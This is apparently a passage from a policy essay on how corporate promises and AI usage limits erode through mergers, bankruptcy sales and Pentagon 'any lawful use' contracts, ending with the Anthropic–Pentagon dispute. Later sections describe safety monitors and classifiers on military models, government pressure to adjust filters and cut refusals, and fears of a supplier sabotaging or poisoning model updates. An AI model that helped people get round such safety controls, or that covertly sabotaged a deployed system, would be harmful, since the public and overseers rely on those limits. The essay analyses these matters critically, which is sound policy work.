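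His co-founder, Jan Koum, told WhatsApp users in a March 2014 blog post, *Setting the record straight*, that "our principles will not change" and that the founders would not have agreed to the deal if it had meant changing their values. Facebook also assured the founders that it would keep WhatsApp free of advertising (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated*). In April 2014 Jessica Rich, head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the purchase. She told them to get users' affirmative consent before making material changes to how they used data already collected.

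In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems, so that Facebook could suggest friends and show more relevant advertisements. WhatsApp would still not give the numbers to advertisers. Existing users could opt out when they accepted the new terms or within 30 days after, according to DW's *WhatsApp to share user numbers with Facebook* (2016). A promise to keep data from outsiders covers less after a merger, because it no longer applies to the new owner.

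An opt-out is also weaker than the consent Rich had asked for. Privacy groups led by EPIC (2016) complained to the FTC that WhatsApp was transferring previously collected data for use in targeted advertising, but the agency brought no case over the change. European data protection authorities had more effect. Hamburg's regulator ordered Facebook to stop collecting German users' data, and in November 2016 Facebook paused its use of WhatsApp data for advertising across Europe.

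The best-known penalty, the European Commission's €110 million fine on Facebook, was for misleading the 2014 review of its WhatsApp takeover and had little to do with privacy (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff had known it. The approval stood because the Commission had already considered what would happen if matching were possible. The fine was roughly half of one per cent of the purchase price, and none of it went to users.

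WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton told Forbes in 2018 that his contract let him collect all his shares early if Facebook introduced "monetization initiatives" without his consent. Facebook's lawyers answered that it was only exploring them. Acton left in 2017 and gave up about $850 million. When his co-founder Jan Koum left the following year, he stood to lose nearly $1 billion in shares by not staying a few months longer, unless his exit counted as a "good-reason resignation", according to Fortune (2018). Clauses like these can compensate a founder if the buyer breaks a promise, but they don't prevent the buyer from doing so.

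WhatsApp finally introduced advertisements in June 2025, in a tab separate from people's chats. Meta replied to critics that nothing changed for anyone who used the app only for personal messages. That is fair, and WhatsApp also introduced full end-to-end encryption while Facebook owned it. Facebook kept that protection, which limited the data it could collect but helped attract users, and abandoned the promises that blocked revenue.

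### Ben & Jerry's and the board that could not sue

The most elaborate attempt to protect a company's values from its buyer was the governance structure agreed when Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever was competing with other bidders and told its chief counsel to help design a structure that would set its bid apart, according to a brief from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the brand's charity. A board with a majority of independent directors kept "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The independent directors chose their own successors.

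The arrangement worked for about two decades, during which Ben & Jerry's campaigned on causes that many food companies would avoid. In July 2021, the company announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever said it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about Ben & Jerry's social mission. But several American states sold their Unilever investments or stopped making new ones, under laws against boycotting Israel.

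In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli rights to a local distributor, who would keep selling in the settlements. According to the board's filing in *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al* (2025), Unilever did not consult the board or get its consent. Because Unilever had sold the business that the board's decision applied to, it didn't need to overrule that decision. The board sued within days, failed to block the sale, and settled that December.

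The truce ended in 2024, when the board sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza. It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the activism. Unilever denied the censorship claims and said the executive had resigned voluntarily. In September 2025 Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, left the company. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he credited the merger agreement with protecting the company's independence for more than 20 years, but said that independence was gone.

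In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. The agreement and the dispute both continued under the new owner. Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, lost her position that month after new eligibility rules for directors.

On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of another. He reasoned that the merger agreement listed all the board's powers, and that suing in the company's name was not among them (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).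 Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. If so, that right did not extend to the independent directors as a group.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly to weaken the social mission. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may well speak out, but it matters more whether they can do so when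 Magnum objects.

Magnum's side has a case. Hart and Zingales warned that a board which picks its own successors works well in charities but badly in companies, because nobody can remove a poor leader. Magnum accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued for defamation, saying the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Either account could be true, but an owner that wanted to remove an awkward board would have reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true.

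DeepMind's founders would probably have been delighted with the Ben & Jerry's agreement, which was public, named the board's responsibilities, and bound a second owner. But it gave the directors authority to make decisions and no clear right to go to court when the owner ignored them.

### Inflection and the promises left in the shell

A buyer can avoid inheriting a company's promises by hiring its staff instead of acquiring it. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, later co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. Inflection was one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models.

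Inflection still existed and was still bound by its commitments. But it soon stopped trying to build the most advanced models, so its promises about testing and securing such models, though never broken, applied to almost nothing. The public lost less than it might have because Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments. A buyer that had signed nothing would have acquired the team and the technology without being bound by any promise.

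Inflection's shareholders were best placed to object, and the payment reportedly returned their money with a modest profit. Britain's competition regulator examined the deal and decided in September 2024 that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, but cleared it because the effect on competition was small. The regulator could have blocked the transfer to protect competition, but not to preserve Inflection's promises.

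### xAI's mergers with Musk's other companies

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing it. CNBC found the change in state records and reported it in August 2025. For most of the fifteen months in between, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

The status was already a weak safeguard, since normally only shareholders can enforce it and Musk controlled the company. Its quiet removal still matters somewhat, because anyone deciding whether to work for xAI or buy its models could have taken the status as a sign of restraint and had no easy way to learn that it was gone.

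xAI then bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined business in February 2026. In Hart and Zingales's example the bidder at least has to win over owners with different values. Musk was on both sides of these deals, so no seller had a reason to demand that the buyer keep xAI's promises. X's users faced the same problem as WhatsApp's, because the company that held their posts and the company that wanted to train models on them now had one owner.

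Voluntary promises made in xAI's name bind SpaceX only if SpaceX chooses to adopt them. California's SB 53, by contrast, applies to anyone who trains a sufficiently large model and counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so reorganising the group or changing its owners doesn't remove the developer's duties or the state attorney general's power to enforce them.

### What a bankrupt company can sell

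Bankruptcy removes most of the ordinary reasons to keep a promise. The company has few future customers to disappoint, and the people running it have to raise money for creditors. Its users' data may be among the most valuable assets it has left.

Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' details but tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case led Congress to change the US bankruptcy code in 2005. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal data can now sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with a court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has had the chance to examine the sale.

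A policy that already allows a transfer weakens this protection. The genetic testing company 23andMe had data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Under its policy, it could sell their information in a bankruptcy, and the same privacy terms would still apply to the data. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to prevent a sale without each customer's consent, and the court appointed an ombudsman.

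The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data and create a privacy advisory board. Most of the states then dropped their objections, but California did not. The judge approved the sale that June. The states did not get the individual consent they had asked for, but they helped turn the privacy policy into conditions of sale. The result also counts as evidence against amoral drift, since a nonprofit outbid a drug company. However, Wojcicki may have bid partly to get her company back, and Regeneron had also promised to follow the privacy policy.

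Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, also declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Google had already hired its founders in August 2024 and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion, in a deal much like Microsoft's with Inflection. The remaining company faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

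In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million. Under the terms in Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needs court approval.

The buyer is getting the adults' chats, which it can use, but not the minors' records. That is probably partly because of the attorneys general, but a buyer also had good reason not to want those records. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, so their accounts had little commercial value and carried the risk of more lawsuits.

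## Government contracts and the "any lawful use" clause

A government can avoid a company's limits on how its product is used by buying the product on terms that override the published policy. It doesn't have to own the company or persuade it to change the policy, which can stay on the company's website and still bind ordinary customers.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use an AI model for anything the law permits. The Pentagon made this its standard approach on 9 January 2026. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

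A company's usage policy can forbid legal uses, but under the "any lawful use" clause only illegal uses are off limits, and the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is illegal. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argued that Hegseth's wording could cover technical limits as well. A model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy obstructs the Pentagon as much as a contract that forbids the request.

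The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for the clause. Voters can remove a government but not a software company's executives, and commanders with many suppliers would struggle to follow a different list of forbidden uses for each. Toh and Mullins (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to leaving the military's rules in private hands. But the argument is strongest where the law already settles which uses are allowed. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. For these weapons, "any lawful use" mostly means any use that the Pentagon's own policy allows.

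By then the Pentagon had plenty of willing suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. According to Warren, the only term the Pentagon disclosed was that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use". Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority.

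The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause. The law firm Thompson Hine explains that it would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The contractor would also be responsible for the AI company behind the product, even if that company had signed nothing. So an AI company that never sold directly to the government could still come under pressure from its resellers to drop a limit on its product's use.

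### What four companies agreed to

Anthropic had the clearest prohibition but could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed it. The best account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's usage policy for military work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even when legal.

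The court described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it with technology, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not access the scores and the monitor could not block anything. In March, *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had given a more optimistic account, based partly on private sources, in which Anthropic's classifiers could refuse requests and its engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because the court relied on evidence that the government did not dispute.

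Anthropic's published constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, but *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes Anthropic's admission that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon announced sanctions on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes excerpts that allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow refer to existing rules. For example, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit has no effect if no rule requires human control. OpenAI's public red line is broader because it rules out directing autonomous weapons systems altogether.

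The Pentagon can also change some of the rules the contract relies on. It can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hegseth's January memorandum set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, though it is unclear whether the board could waive parts of the directive.

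After a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional contract language on 2 March. Under this language, the government may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon "understands" that this prohibits deliberate tracking with personal information bought from companies. The two sides had agreed to the change but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it the next day.

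Google's April 2026 agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which cites The Information, the parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, so "should not" looks more like a statement of intent. The human oversight condition may also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google has not objected to domestic mass surveillance that a human supervises.

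Google's weapons language is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it mentions target selection. But Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and Google reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google nevertheless describes its position in much the same terms as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Legal experts cited by The Decoder thought that Google's safety clauses were unenforceable.

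The least is known about xAI's deal, made in February. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) described it as having no apparent restrictions. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts through a lawsuit, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found a section on oversight in OpenAI's documents but not in xAI's or Google's. This is weak evidence that xAI and Google have no such section, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

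| Question | Anthropic (original terms) | OpenAI (February 2026, amended in March) | Google (April 2026) | xAI (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or statement of intent? | Prohibition | Prohibitions, mostly tied to existing rules | Statement of intent | No limit reported |
| Does it go beyond existing law? | Yes | Probably on purchased data; not clearly on weapons | Only as an aim | Apparently not |
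| Who can observe use? | The Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI too, by its own account | Probably only the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Who controls the safety stack? | Anthropic trains the model but cannot intervene once it is in use | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which must help change it on request | Unknown |
| What can the company do about a breach? | Complain under the contract or stop supplying new models | End the contract | No veto; other remedies unpublished | Unknown |

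### OpenAI's claim to have stronger terms

OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argued that Anthropic had relied mainly on a usage policy, whereas OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep full control of its safety stack and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract locked in the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood, so later changes in the law could not loosen the limits.

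Lawyers were mostly unconvinced by the contractual limits. Tillipman argued that the government would interpret the laws cited in the agreement, so the limits would last only as long as its interpretation did. She also worried about the word "intentionally", because if an analyst investigating a foreign target got a report full of information about Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not intended to watch them. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this was "the get out of jail free card right there".

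The claim about locking in current law is also doubtful. The excerpts that OpenAI published give a date only for Directive 3000.09. They cite the surveillance laws and a presidential order on intelligence without specifying a version. Mowshowitz reported that almost every legal opinion he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading, and he cited one law firm chief executive's view that the "applicable laws" can change. Charlie Bullock, whom he also quoted, thought the March language was significantly better on surveillance but did nothing about weapons. Bullock cautioned that nobody could say anything definite without the full contract.

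OpenAI's technical argument is better. A company that can detect and block forbidden requests has a protection that Anthropic lacked, and Tillipman thought the safety stack might be the most meaningful safeguard in the deal. But she asked which term would prevail if the stack blocked something that "all lawful purposes" allowed. Mowshowitz explained that both sides fought over wording because, under a bare "all lawful use" clause, building a filter to stop lawful requests might breach the contract. A written prohibition gives the company a legal basis for the filter. The March amendment may therefore matter more for what it lets OpenAI block than for what a court would enforce.

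Sam Altman made the protection sound less secure when he told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That would give OpenAI bargaining power only while its models are better than the alternatives. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

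The contract papers do not settle the matter, because the government blacked out OpenAI's entire "System Oversight" section before releasing them. Biddle also found a clause under which OpenAI engineers help government employees install and use the system, including in combat commands. OpenAI presents its staff as a safeguard. They may well notice misuse, but their job is also to make the product useful to the people they would have to report.

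Another released document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI's denial is specific and may be correct, but the draft still shows that the Pentagon wanted to limit the model's refusals as well as the contract's restrictions.

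The value of cloud-only deployment is also disputed. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its agreement does not allow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that weapons would use such models through the cloud anyway.

### A test case: purchased location data

Suppose a military agency buys a year of location records for two million American phones from a data broker. It asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor, and to write a profile of each one. An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about 1,000 working years. The cost of that labour used to protect most people from this kind of scrutiny, but a model removes most of that cost.

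The law offers limited protection against government surveillance that uses purchased data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it could buy. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, wrote in March 2026 that current law lets intelligence agencies use commercial databases to analyse Americans. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his description of the law is close to the agency's.

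The profiles could therefore be lawful and still be what most people mean by mass surveillance. A contract that allows every lawful use would permit profiles that a ban on mass surveillance would prohibit. Anthropic had argued this to the Pentagon, saying that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". According to Mowshowitz, the two sides finally failed to reach a deal because the Pentagon insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

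Anthropic's original terms would almost certainly prohibit the profiles. The agency might argue that its project was not "mass" surveillance, a term with no standard definition in American law, but that would be hard to defend when the project covered two million people. However, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts and would probably learn of the project only from a leak.

OpenAI's February text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with the laws it listed. The agency could argue that records anyone can buy are not private and that its internal rules are a constraint, so the text would probably have allowed the profiles. The March text specifically mentions commercially acquired information and, on a plain reading, forbids the profiles.

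To test that reading, Carson imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it. The lawyer could say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in intelligence law that covers intercepting communications but not analysing purchased data. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could mean following particular people over time, so a single search for everyone who had visited a certain mosque would count as neither.

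The argument about "surveillance" is weak because it would give the words about purchased data almost no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The argument about one-off searches is stronger, but it poorly fits two million profiles that track named people over a whole year. OpenAI would have a decent case in court. It might also detect the project through its classifiers, and would then have to decide whether to block work that the Pentagon considered lawful.

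The outcome may also depend on which agency bought the data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained such a provision, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran.

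Under Google's Pentagon deal, the agency could have an officer review some of the profiles and call this appropriate human oversight. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, Google probably could not see the queries on a network cut off from the internet. If its Gemini model refused to write the profiles, the government could ask Google to help adjust the filters.

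**xAI.** No publicly known term would prevent the work.

Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data and whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyse that data. She also asked whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance, in which Americans' information turns up in a search aimed at someone else.

### What a company can do after a breach

Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic did discover the profiles. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. Tillipman explains that many of the AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible and fall outside the usual disputes law. Under these, the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Money would be a poor remedy either way, because the company would struggle to show what the surveillance had cost it.

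OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms. The risk of losing a useful model might deter the Pentagon from a breach, but if one occurred, the agency would already have its profiles by the time OpenAI ended the agreement. A company may also be unable to end a contract in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

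Israel reportedly used a contract to guard against suppliers withdrawing their services. In 2021 its government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms prevented the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott or denying service to particular government bodies. In October 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that neither company could suspend Israel's access even if the government broke their terms of service.

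Google has maintained that its usual terms and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus. Both accounts could be right if Israel has to follow the rules but Google has agreed not to enforce them by cutting off service. An "any lawful use" clause removes the rules, while the reported Nimbus terms would keep them but remove Google's main penalty for breaking them. In 2024 Google assured DeepMind staff that its terms of service legally bound cloud customers, but this did not address whether Google had agreed not to cut off service.

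Microsoft, which lost the bidding for Nimbus, was freer to act. In September 2025 it disabled some services used by an Israeli military unit after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

### Google's withdrawal from a drone contest

A company can refuse work much more easily before a customer depends on it. In early 2026 Google was competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to build software that would turn spoken commands such as "left" into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the contest, but on 11 February it told the government that it was pulling out. According to The Next Web, it officially cited a lack of "resourcing", while records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

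Google had deleted its public ban on weapons work a year earlier, so no published promise required it to withdraw. The case is evidence that people inside a company can sometimes uphold a limit after the company has deleted the written rule. But Google gave up only a chance at a prize that was small for a company of its size, and by giving a business reason for withdrawing, it avoided setting a precedent that staff could cite later.

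The withdrawal may also have denied the Pentagon very little. General-purpose models are good at turning spoken orders into instructions, and two months later Google agreed to supply Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon could argue that a commander giving the orders aloud provides the "appropriate human oversight and control" called for in Google's contract.

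## Government retaliation: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Google left the drone contest before the Pentagon depended on its software. Anthropic could not withdraw as easily, because US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. A federal judge in California ruled most of these actions illegal in August 2026. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a narrower exclusion that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

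### The demand and the two restrictions

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were already in place when it won its Pentagon agreement in July 2025.

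In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Both arguments are largely about how the models fail, which their developer is well placed to judge. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".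 Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

He was making the same case in public. In January he published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Newspapers reported on the talks, and both negotiators complained about the "noise". The publicity later became central to the lawsuits.

The two restrictions still allowed most military work. The surveillance ban protected only Americans, so an agency could use Claude to watch a foreign population. The weapons ban did not cover targeting support, because a system is not autonomous if Claude only suggests targets and an officer decides whether to strike. On its face, the ban would allow an officer to approve a hundred suggestions an hour, with 36 seconds for each.

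### The ultimatum and the order

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", according to Heck's undisputed account. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

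Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon can't do without it. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that an essential product is risky when its maker might withhold it, which explains some of the tension. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them against its will would have made the danger worse.

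Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated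 to the military.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all military systems within 180 days.

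### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two laws that a supplier has to challenge in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The laws look alike but define a supply chain risk differently, which partly explains the split result.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's response in 2010 to attacks on military systems through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
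| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Finding the Pentagon must make | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
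| Court | Federal district court, here in California | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the definition in § 3252. Lin rejected this because the law targets covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and a supplier that writes its limits into a contract and defends them in public is not acting covertly. She reasoned that if stubbornness in negotiations made a company a potential adversary, the law would hardly restrict the Pentagon.

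The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. Government lawyers did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could put something harmful in an update. Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and criticised the Pentagon publicly.

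She also found procedural failures. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the law requires them to. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

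Her finding on free speech has broader implications. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. If it did, the government could win only by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not believe the government's claim that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The restrictions had been in place for two years without worrying anyone, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The government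 was also still trying to work with the company. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports cited in the ruling described the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, as already deploying it.

Lin also held that the government had violated due process by labeling Anthropic a security risk without first letting it respond. The violation mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

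### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

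At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that tests of the current model settled much, because the AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

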